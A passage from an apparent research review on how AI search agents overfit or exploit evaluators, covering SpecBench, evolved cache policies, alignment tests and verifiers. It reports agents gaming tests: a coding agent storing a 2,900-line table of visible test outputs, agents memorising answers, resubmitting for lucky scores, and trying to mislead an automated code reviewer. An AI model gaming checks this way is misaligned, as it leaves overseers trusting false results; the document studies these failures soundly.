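In the alternative method, the agent never sees the data. It writes dozens of replacement parts for the model, such as new ways to rescale the inputs, and an ordinary tuning program then chooses among them by validation score. The validation set therefore influences the final model only through the tuning program. On the same four datasets and with the same 50 trials, this method did 1.3% better than tuning without the agent's parts.

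In tests on 45 datasets, the extra parts helped the simple network most on small regression datasets, where a model predicts a number. They improved it by 3.7% on small datasets and 1.6% on medium ones. On large ones, the effect for the simple network and two other kinds of model was between −0.4% and +0.1%. A larger menu also gives the tuning program more chances to get a good validation score by luck, which should do the most harm where validation sets are smallest, but real improvements seem to have outweighed any additional overfitting. However, one already well-tuned model got 0.8% worse on medium and large classification datasets. Sergazinov and colleagues also decided against a far larger menu, with separate settings for each part, because they expected it to overfit datasets of this size.

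An evaluator can be even smaller. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper version of OSWorld, a benchmark on which AI systems operate a desktop computer. They wanted a small subset of its 295 tasks on which models would get about the same scores as on the full set. An ordinary optimisation program started from 100 different subsets and swapped tasks for as long as a swap brought the pattern of scores closer to the full benchmark's. The evaluator consisted of nine models' results, so in effect it had nine examples.

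To check the method, Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the search with one model left out and then compared that model's score on the subset with its score on all 295 tasks. They did this for each model in turn:

| Subset | Average error for the left-out model, in points |
|---|---|
| 49 tasks, chosen by search | 4.36 |
| 50 tasks, chosen by search | 2.16 |
| 51 tasks, chosen by search | 4.21 |
| 50 tasks, drawn at random from each level of difficulty | 4.02 |

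Aggarwal and colleagues adopted a subset of 50 tasks, a size at which the search appears to halve the error of random choice. But with 49 or 51 tasks, the search has a slightly higher error than random choice has at 50. A real advantage wouldn't disappear when the size changes by one task, so much of the low error at 50 is probably luck. The average error of the three searches, 3.6 points, is a more realistic forecast for a new model. Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 for its stable ranking rather than its low error. It was the smallest size at which the models stayed in nearly the same order, both at that size and at the two neighbouring sizes. This protects the ranking from a lucky choice of size but doesn't make the error estimate more reliable.

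With 32 tasks, the search had an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.1 for choosing tasks at random within each difficulty level and 5.9 for choosing them completely at random. A more complex method, which used the other eight models to estimate each model's general ability, had an error of 7.9 points. Eight models may be too few to fit this method, and its assumptions may also be wrong.

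### Size, budget, access and instruction

The agent experiments differ in all four respects:

| Search | Scored on | Budget | What the agent could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer with exact scores | 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | Up to several hundred rounds | Scores | Validation and test results close on all eight tasks |
| Explorer with one-bit feedback | Same | 50 attempts | Whether it had improved | Differences of 0.0 to 1.9 points on five tasks |
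| Explorer in the stress test | 200 to 5,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | At least 15 rounds | Validation examples and labels | Gap above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| AIRA2 | 10% of the labelled data | 72 hours, eight processors | Scores | Test results kept improving |
| AIRA2 with self-scoring | Splits the agents chose | Same | All the labelled data | No improvement after 24 hours |
| Autoresearch on tables | One validation set per dataset | 50 rounds | The data | 0.1% behind ordinary tuning |

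Budget size explains little here. Explorers with exact scores made several times as many attempts as those with one-bit feedback, and neither group overfitted much. The two versions of AIRA2 had the same time and hardware but got very different results. In both studies, agents that could handle the evaluation data themselves did worse, although each study also changed other conditions.

Only Bertran and colleagues varied the instruction, and they always combined the demanding version with full access, so the demanding instruction is untested on agents that can see only exact scores. Such an agent could still get a high score with the majority vote of coin flips, which needs only exact scores. A capable agent may well know that attack from its training, and the explorers' good behaviour under a neutral instruction doesn't show whether it would use the attack under a demanding one.

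## What changes when the evaluator is wrong rather than noisy?

The research agents in the last section mostly faced sampling error. If the evaluator has a systematic fault instead, more test cases of the same kind won't help. The number of evaluations still matters, because each new candidate is another chance to hit the fault, but how much it matters depends on when the search stops.

### The first pass or the top score

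Suppose a language model proposes programs at random and a verifier checks them. Of the proposals, 10% are good and pass, 1% are bad but pass because of a fault in the verifier, and the rest fail. If the search stops at the first pass, the program it returns has a 1 in 11 chance of being bad, whatever the budget. A larger budget makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't change the share of passing programs that are bad.

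Suppose the verifier also scores each passing program, and the search makes all k evaluations and keeps the top scorer. If the fault gives bad programs the highest scores, the search returns a bad program whenever at least one passes, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^k. If good programs always score higher, the search can return a bad one only if no good one has passed.

| Proposals, k | Something passes | First pass is bad | Top scorer is bad, if bad programs score highest | Top scorer is bad, if good programs score highest |
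|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 69% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9% | 63% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The first-pass column starts below 9% only because short searches often return nothing. When the search selects the program with the top score, the same increase in budget can ruin the search or make it almost perfectly safe, depending on which kind of program the evaluator ranks higher.

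How safe it is to stop at the first program that passes depends on how often the proposals are good. If good programs that pass made up 0.1% of proposals instead of 10%, the first program to pass would be bad 91% of the time. The calculation also assumes that every proposal comes from the same distribution. A system that patches its last program after each rejection may get better at passing without getting better at the task, which would make a longer search riskier under either rule.

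### Tests for misaligned models

The same distinction matters for tests of whether an AI model is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. Matt MacDermott argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, that developers should use such a test to check finished models but should not train models to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training models against monitors of their written reasoning, lists his argument.

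In his example, one training idea in ten produces an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass. Suppose the developers test each finished model, discard it if it fails and start again with another random idea. Then 9% of attempts produce an aligned model that passes and another 9% produce a misaligned one that passes, so half of the passing models are aligned. If the developers instead penalise failure during training, the misaligned models probably learn to pass, and only 10% of the passing models are aligned.

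MacDermott admits that the second figure is a guess about how the penalty would affect training. He also admits that real validation isn't purely random, since developers use earlier results to choose new ideas and usually want the highest score rather than a pass. He still thinks validation is much closer to random search than to training.

The benefit also depends on how many ideas work and how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several independent tests would help. In the original example, a model that passed two would have a 90% chance of being aligned, but only if misaligned models that pass the first test are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second.

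One commenter objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. The budget would then matter again, even under a first-pass rule. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned half the time. But if the developers allow up to five attempts, a model that passes is aligned only 21% of the time, and if they keep trying until something passes, this falls to 10%. Every failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, and a search that doesn't stop will eventually get a misaligned model past the test. The reply was that some ideas would probably fail even if alignment were easy, so testing would still help.

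A longer response, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the claim that training on the test is always worse. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test tends to push the last fraction towards 1, which makes a pass uninformative. But it may also raise the odds, before the test, that a model is aligned. In MacDermott's example, training on the test would be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. The response suggests that this could happen if a model's values settle early in training, while the model is still too weak to fool the test. A badly chosen test could instead lower the share of aligned models. For instance, a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes may favour those that never confess honestly.

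Discarding models is also expensive. MacDermott's procedure needs between five and six training runs on average, and each run costs $10 billion in the response's hypothetical example. According to the response, developers with a good test and several attempts should use the results to learn which ideas are bad, rather than keep drawing ideas at random. Using the results this way would make the search adaptive. Neither side offers experimental evidence, and the size of both effects of training on a test is an empirical question.

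### Errors with heavy tails

In the table of proposals, bad programs had the highest scores by assumption. When scores have no upper limit, the winner's quality depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, and true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors follow the same bell curve, on average half of the winner's score comes from true quality, so more searching keeps finding better candidates.

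Now suppose that the error has a *heavy tail*, which means that the chance of a very large error falls slowly as the size increases. Let the chance of an error above a large value x be 1/(2x²). One candidate in 200 then has an error above 10, while a true quality above 10 is so rare that no search would ever find it. A score above 10 is therefore almost certainly due to error and contains very little information about quality. The average true quality of the winner is roughly:

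| Candidates | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

With the heavy tail, true quality improves over the first few candidates and then falls back towards that of a random candidate.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem for language models trained against a reward model. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. If the reward model's error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the original model. Kwa et al. call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

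The example above shows why a KL penalty may not help. Errors above 10,000 occur once in 200 million answers. Suppose training makes the model give such answers 1% of the time and leaves the other 99% unchanged. The average reward rises by at least 100, but true quality stays the same because the answers with enormous errors are of average quality. The KL divergence is only about 0.14 nats, less than for picking the better of two answers. If scores followed a bell curve, a divergence that small could raise the average by at most about 0.5 standard deviations.

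Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so heavy tails probably do not explain why true reward eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The theory assumes that error is independent of quality, which may not hold for the unfamiliar answers that Gao and colleagues blamed for the fall. Kwa and colleagues still expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error, since many real-world quantities have heavy tails.

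A test suite's score can't exceed 100%, so its error is bounded. But if good programs rarely pass nearly every test, a worthless program that does will mislead the search as badly as a heavy-tailed error would.

### Thirty programming tasks with two test suites

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a test suite can mislead coding agents and the people who rely on them. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite, averaging 59 tests, that checks each feature separately. A hidden suite, averaging 93 tests, checks the same features in combination, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query.

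The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. *Reward hacking* means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Luck can't explain gaps of tens of percentage points, though some test suites are small. The SQL database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one changes the hidden pass rate by about nine percentage points.

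Almost every agent had a near-perfect visible score, but the hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 or 28 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. But size was a coarse predictor, with an R² of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger programs have many more interactions between features than a list of single-feature tests can cover.

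Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Claude Code, an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, still had gaps of about 43 to 48 points.

The effect of the search strategy was inconsistent. The researchers combined each coding agent with three strategies:

- AIDE explores a tree of programs and builds on the highest-scoring one.
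- Autoresearch follows a single chain of edits and keeps the best program so far.
- Linear also follows a single chain, but returns the last program whatever its score.

With Claude Code, the three strategies produced nearly the same gap. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Autoresearch produced the largest gap and AIDE the highest hidden score. With a third agent, OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. Linear doesn't select programs by score, so its large gap with Claude Code must come from how the agent writes and revises them, not from picking a lucky one. The researchers conclude that the choice of model affects the gap more than the choice of search strategy does.

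More search did not close the gap. The average gap over the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout, and it rose in the later steps for Codex and Claude Code. The worst cases persisted and often became worse. Among the strategies, this average rose for AIDE and Linear but was flatter for Autoresearch.

An earlier study by the same team gives figures for the effect of budget. Agents rewrote 43 GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then tested whether each rewritten kernel sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. This gap can grow just because more kernels have become faster, so it doesn't show that agents lost earlier real gains.

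The same study used ten contest problems from ALE-bench, where only some test cases counted towards the visible score. Agents improved the visible score without any real improvement in 46.8% of these runs, compared with 73.8% of the kernel runs. The contest scores differed mainly in how many cases they covered, while the kernel scores measured different things. We would expect the higher rate for kernels if systematic error is harder to avoid, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

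### How much of the gap is unfinished work

A partly working compiler will usually pass more of the simple tests than the complicated ones, so it can produce a positive gap even if its programmer never tried to exploit the tests. Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap is still a fair measure because the specification requires everything in the hidden suite, and a reference program for each task passes both suites. Their argument shows that the agents' programs are incomplete, but not that optimising for the visible tests made them so.

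The researchers' own inspection supports the objection, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together, or from missed edge cases. In one database, each command had its own code, and no part of the program tracked the columns created by a join. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. According to the paper, this agent was not deliberately reward hacking. Unfinished work also explains the larger gaps of weaker models at least as well as gaming does.

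Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, is a partial baseline because nobody tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of those tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. AIDE's median gap on the same task was 55 points. So a difference in difficulty between the two suites doesn't explain most of the usual gap on this task.

But the compiler is an imperfect baseline because its developers had used a different test suite, the GCC torture tests. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 come from that suite, which probably makes the gap look smaller. The suite also has no tests for whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. Most of the compiler's failures were failures to reject such programs, so much of its 14.5 points comes from what another evaluator didn't test. A better baseline would be the same agents working from the specification alone,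 with no tests to run.

Adding tests that combine features also had mixed results. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three hidden tests. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. If missing tests had been the only problem, adding them should have helped more consistently.

The visible score is too high whatever causes the gap, but the cause helps predict what a longer search will do. An agent that has passed every visible test gets no signal to finish its work, so its gap may stay the same. A deliberate exploit can replace working code, as happened in one run on the C compiler. AIDE had already found a genuine 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex then used an existing compiler to work out the correct output of every visible test program and stored the results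 in a 2,900-line table. AIDE selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Stopping early protects against a faulty evaluator only if a genuine solution can reach the threshold. A rule to stop at the first program above 50% would have kept the genuine compiler, but a rule that required 90% would have rejected it and accepted the table.

### Two flaws in evolutionary searches

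In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw that some searches found and others didn't. A language model stores information about the text it has read in a memory called the KV cache. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that decide which parts of this memory to discard, and scored each program by how well the model still answered questions about long texts.

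The winning programs from two of four 500-iteration runs scored 95.6, almost matching the 95.7 that the model got with its full memory. An edit had removed a few characters from the line that picks the most important memory entries, so the programs kept every entry, and the evaluator didn't check how many they kept. With that line repaired, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The researchers' best policy scored 84.6 on the same test.

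The paper reports when the fault appeared for a later run of 1,500 iterations, but not for those earlier runs. At iteration 1073, the leading program was genuine and scored 90.7. By iteration 1264, it had been replaced by a program with the same fault that scored 95.6. This time the edit was in code that comments marked as off limits, but the language model's instructions didn't mention the restriction and OpenEvolve didn't enforce it.

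If every iteration had the same small chance of producing this fault, its appearance in two of four runs would imply a chance of about 0.14% per iteration. A run of 1,500 iterations would then produce it almost 90% of the time. Four runs with different settings are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows why a rare fault becomes likely in a long search. Once the fault appears, top-score selection will almost always keep it, because a program that discards most of the memory is very unlikely to outscore one that discards nothing. A search that stopped at the first score above 90 would have ended by iteration 1073, before a program with this fault had the top score. The researchers fixed the evaluator by treating any program that keeps the wrong number of entries as invalid, whatever its score.

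Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027), in *VULCAN*, found a flaw that didn't depend on a long search. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to evolve rules for a cache, a small, fast data store that must remove old items to make room for new ones. Each rule gave the simulator a figure for the memory its own records needed per item. For some rules this figure was 16 bytes when they actually used up to 40, so the simulated cache held more items than it had room for and appeared to perform better.

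The paper's detailed account reports this fault in all fifty rules from a run of fifty iterations, though its main text mentions only several, including the best one. If all fifty had it, the language model made the mistake from the start, rather than the search finding it later, and the evaluator rewarded it. In that case, neither limiting the search to ten attempts nor stopping at the first pass would have prevented it.

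Dwivedula and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Code, which used the same language model but could also read the simulator's code and run commands. With this access, none of its ten rules exploited the memory count. The evaluator's scores were still not trustworthy, because four of the rules changed internal values they were only supposed to read, and one contained a memory error in a function the evaluator never ran.

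Restricting what the model could write prevented faults of this kind. When the model could only choose which of eight preselected items to remove, it had no access to the memory count, but its best rules were hardly better than the standard ones they started from. The researchers' own system, Vulcan, lets the model write the formula that ranks all the items and leaves the record-keeping to trusted code.

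### An agent that became less prone to reward hacking

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a longer search was followed by less reward hacking. The paper comes from Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench. For eight days, a system called AIDE² rewrote a research agent's code and tested each new version on a set of research tasks. The agent had access only to public scores while it worked on a task, but AIDE² chose between versions by their private scores on separate data. It accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites.

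The researchers then tested three versions on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. As in the earlier kernel study, a version counted as reward hacking if its kernel ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. There were 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train:

| Agent | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% |
| Version from step 47 | 39% |
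| Version from step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine of the 38 combinations, or roughly twice its standard error if the combinations are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because the same kernel can appear with several models. The final version and the human-developed agent differ by only about three combinations, which could easily be chance.

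This result is consistent with SpecBench because the two searches used different evaluators. On SpecBench, more steps gave an agent more chances to fit the visible tests. AIDE² rejected rewrites that raised public scores without raising private ones, so fitting only the public tests gave an agent no advantage. But private scores would not remove a fault that both sets of tests share. The kernel result also comes from a single run of AIDE².

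The researchers could not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. The final instructions include a reminder that a private test will follow and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Such reminders may not be reliable. In the earlier kernel study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking. Two of the four ways of triggering the review lowered the rate on kernels from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two did not help. But one of the two successful triggers increased the rate on the contest problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

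The final version also has a rule meant to avoid picking lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on test runs, it never changed the choice. Another rewrite repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed. The researchers point out that the agent fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair could have raised the agent's score too, so it is weak evidence about what the agent would do if cheating would raise its score more.

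## Are human researchers or automated optimizers the better model of a capable AI facing a verifier?

A test suite checks a program on a limited number of cases. A stricter evaluator would require a proof that covers every case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes evaluators of this kind for powerful AI systems, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such guarantees among its research directions.

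The design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that a plan meets the specification in the world model, using either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For example, an AI that schedules driverless lorries might submit each route plan with a proof that no lorry will injure anyone, and the lorries would move only if the proof was correct.

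A correct proof doesn't rely on a sample of cases, so it has no sampling error. If the verifier has no bugs, an unsafe plan can pass only because of a systematic error in the world model or the specification. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or how the AI found its plan. The kind of searcher therefore matters only if the world model or specification has errors, because it can affect how likely the AI is to submit a plan that relies on one.

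Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an n-step plan that provably meets the specification in the model also meets it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

The bound requires ε to hold for the plan the AI submits. Suppose the world model wrongly treats a weak bridge as strong enough for a loaded lorry, and one possible route in a thousand crosses it. An AI that picks routes without regard to this error will rarely use the bridge. But if the bridge is a shortcut, an AI that returns the fastest approved route will use it every time, so the chance of an error in its plan is close to 100%.

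One safeguard is to write a specification that a plan can satisfy completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a plan passes, the AI has nothing to gain by searching further, as under the first-pass rule in the last section. Another safeguard is a cautious world model. It can allow for a set of possible pedestrian behaviours instead of predicting one, and the proof must hold for all of them. This makes errors less likely, but the verifier will also reject more safe plans, so the AI may need more attempts.

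Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could cause the most worrying disasters only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that the world can be modeled accurately enough despite its complexity. But the AI's model could be more accurate than the verifier's. A capable AI might then know, before it submits anything, where the verifier's model is wrong, which is where unsafe plans can pass.

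### Three kinds of searcher

To predict what such an AI would do, we can look at three kinds of searcher already observed. Here, *classical optimizers* are automatic methods that lack a general understanding of the task, such as Bayesian optimisation, genetic algorithms and gradient descent.

| | Human research communities | Classical optimizers | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluations | From one per idea to tens of thousands in a large contest | Tens to millions | Usually tens to hundreds per run, with many runs in parallel |
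| Memory | People forget, but published code and results remain | Exact scores, or their effects on a model's weights | The current session, plus any files the agent can read |
| Motive to raise the score | Publication, prizes and rankings | The score is the only objective | Depends on training and instructions |
| Knowledge of the evaluator | Its purpose and often its known flaws | Scores, sometimes gradients | Its purpose, and its code if the agent has access |
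| Preference for sensible candidates | Strong | Only what the designer builds in | Strong, learned largely from human work |

Language-model agents resemble people in the last two rows and can resemble optimizers in the first three. They can also remember more than their designers intend. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read a parallel run's work through shared version-control files and left notes for "future runs". Zrnic and Hardt's guarantee for analysts who gradually forget old results would not cover agents that keep such records.

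### The case for human researchers

A hyperparameter tuner chooses settings by their predicted score, so it would submit an absurd configuration as readily as a sensible one with the same prediction. A capable AI also understands what a plan is for, such as getting a lorry across a bridge without it falling off. If it proposes plans because they should work, it will encounter only the verifier errors that sensible plans happen to trigger, which may exclude many of them.

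Current agents propose sensible candidates. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents looked for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of small language models. Each team worked on one of ten behaviours, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but none of the test examples.

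Most of the agents' methods came from the published literature. To reduce sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This agrees with Bertran and colleagues' finding that a few words are usually enough to describe an agent's successful strategy.

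Two things weaken this evidence. Beating an untrained model is easy, and a method can do it even if its score is badly inflated. The second is that when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The agents had the same good sense in both cases, so it was not enough to compensate for a narrow evaluator.

The most reassuring evidence on human researchers, from ImageNet and Kaggle, is about sampling error, because fresh examples labelled in the same way don't reveal systematic errors. This is a more serious weakness for a guide to verifiers, because a verifier that checks proofs has only systematic errors.

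People don't reliably resist an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing. In social science, statistically significant results are easier to publish than null results, which show no clear effect. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 articles from political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null results in their abstracts. Briggs and colleagues use a simple model to estimate that significant results are ten to a hundred times as likely to be published as null ones.

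*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from the willingness to report it. According to the paper, research on p-hacking assumes that scientists at leading journals are able to find the truth but that pressure leads them away from it. The argument from understanding covers only ability, so a capable AI could understand exactly why the bridge is unsafe and still submit the route.

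### The case for optimizers

Machines can make far more attempts than people for the same money. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200. The language model behind each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the hardware that trained the models. In that time the agents tested roughly 150 methods.

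The more proposals a searcher makes, the more likely it is that at least one exploits a fault in the evaluator by accident. The study collected 30 ideas from people and 1,601 methods from agents. If one proposal in a thousand exploited a fault by accident, the human ideas would have a 3% chance of containing at least one that did, and the agents' methods would have an 80% chance. People and agents would then produce different results even if they had equally good sense and honest motives.

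An AI may also pursue the score for its own sake. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitoring system identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This is pure random search, since only the noise varies. It wouldn't work against a verifier that always returns the same result for the same plan.

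The other cheating attempts required more understanding. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its code. Some attempts did both or combined one of them with re-running. None of these attempts got a method into the top three. They also show why an AI could be more dangerous to a verifier than people or classical optimizers. It can combine a person's knowledge of the evaluator with a machine's persistence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test had made great efforts to learn how their scorer worked.

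Automated program repair tools are optimizers facing something like a verifier, since they change a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) checked patches from four of these tools with independent tests. Depending on the tool, only 13.8 to 41.6% of the patches passed all the independent tests, so most patches that passed the original tests were still wrong in some way.

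But these tools use little information about what a program is for, so they may rarely propose correct patches. A capable AI should propose them more often. Classical optimizers also don't all overfit badly. In hyperparameter tuning, Bayesian optimisation overfitted only slightly more than random search. Calling an AI an optimizer therefore doesn't tell us much about how badly it will overfit.

### People and programs on the same tasks

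In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues compared repair tools with novice programmers on small programs from an introductory course, judging both by tests that had not been used to write the patches. They found that the novices overfitted too, and that the tools did no worse. Of the comparisons described here, this one comes closest to measuring the same gap for people and programs, but the people were beginners and the tools were classical optimizers rather than language-model agents.

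Kaggle competitions provide many human results to compare with those of AI agents. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) reports an increase from 39.6% to 47.7% in the share of past competitions in which its agents won a medal. A medal shows how well an agent's final submission ranks against human entries, but not whether the agent's validation scores were more inflated than the entrants' public scores. To find out, a researcher would need to give agents and humans the same public test set and number of submissions, then compare the gap between public and private scores for each group.

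In Chen and colleagues' study, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, which was a severe handicap because a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of the benchmarks. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

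Selection also favoured the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150, while the top human idea was the best of about four. If all methods were equally good and their scores had independent noise with standard deviation s, selection would inflate the agents' top score by about 2.6s and the top human score by 1.0s. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the upward bias and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

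The agents did about as well in 30 further runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction, so the comparison also doesn't show that they lacked ideas.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared specification searches by people and agents. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, and compared the results with a random sample of 20 human teams:

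| | Specifications per team or run | Estimates significantly below zero | Estimates significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 15.9 | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| Codex | 17.9 | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code | 52.9 | 19.3% | 3.8% |

Claude Code tried more than three times as many specifications as the human teams, but this would give a dishonest analyst only a modest advantage. If the specifications were equally noisy and independent, the most extreme of 53 estimates would be about 30% further from the average than the most extreme of 16. Codex's specifications were also more alike than the other two groups', which would give it fewer effective chances to find an extreme result.

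In the same study, human teams that favoured tougher immigration laws reported slightly more negative effects on average than neutral teams (−0.013 against −0.001 standard deviations). The agents' average estimates hardly changed when the prompt told them that they held such a belief. Agents may be less biased than people, or one sentence in a prompt may not affect them the way a real conviction affects a person. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social policy, so the study can't measure how far the human or agent estimates are from it.

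In contests where people and programs attack the same fixed defence, skilled people have often found weaknesses that automated attacks missed, so the side that makes more attempts doesn't always win.

None of these studies gives people and language-model agents the same evaluator, budget and access and then measures both gaps on fresh data. We therefore can't tell from them whether people or agents overfit more under equal conditions.

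### Objective and access

The kind of searcher may matter less than its objective and what it can access. Bertran and colleagues' stress test supports this view, because their agents trained on the validation examples only when they could access them and were given a demanding instruction. Askarbekuly and colleagues provide a harder test, because they gave two agents the same objective and access.

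The task was to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, using an error-prone computer transcript. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. They started from a blank program and could change it but not the scorer, which measured errors on 258 recordings. When the program made a mistake, the failure report included the correct answer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
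|---|---|---|
| Error score, averaged over three runs | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Experiments used | 12 to 13 | 16 to 30 |
| Verse numbers written into the program | 0 in every run | 19, 39 and 41 |

Codex and Claude Code developed the same general method for matching transcripts to verses. Codex then lowered its error score to less than a tenth of Claude Code's, largely by storing the answers for individual recordings. Both were language-model agents with the same objective and access, so the kind of searcher, the objective and the access can't explain this difference.

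In a second study, the researchers added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped memorising and lost its advantage on the visible data. It had exploited the first evaluator more than Claude Code had, and it also wrote the better general solution. On the hidden recordings, its errors in identifying and dividing verses averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, though it missed one recording that contained no recitation. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, we can't tell which of them stopped the memorising, and three runs per agent are too few for firm conclusions about either product.

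In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues told both agents to look for defensible analyses and select the results that best supported the hypothesis. Claude Code, which had never memorised an answer in the other study, declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two under neutral instructions. Codex did so in five, up from three. The two studies used slightly different versions of Claude, and obeying a slanted instruction is different from cheating unasked, but the results don't support a general claim that Claude Code is honest and Codex games its tests.

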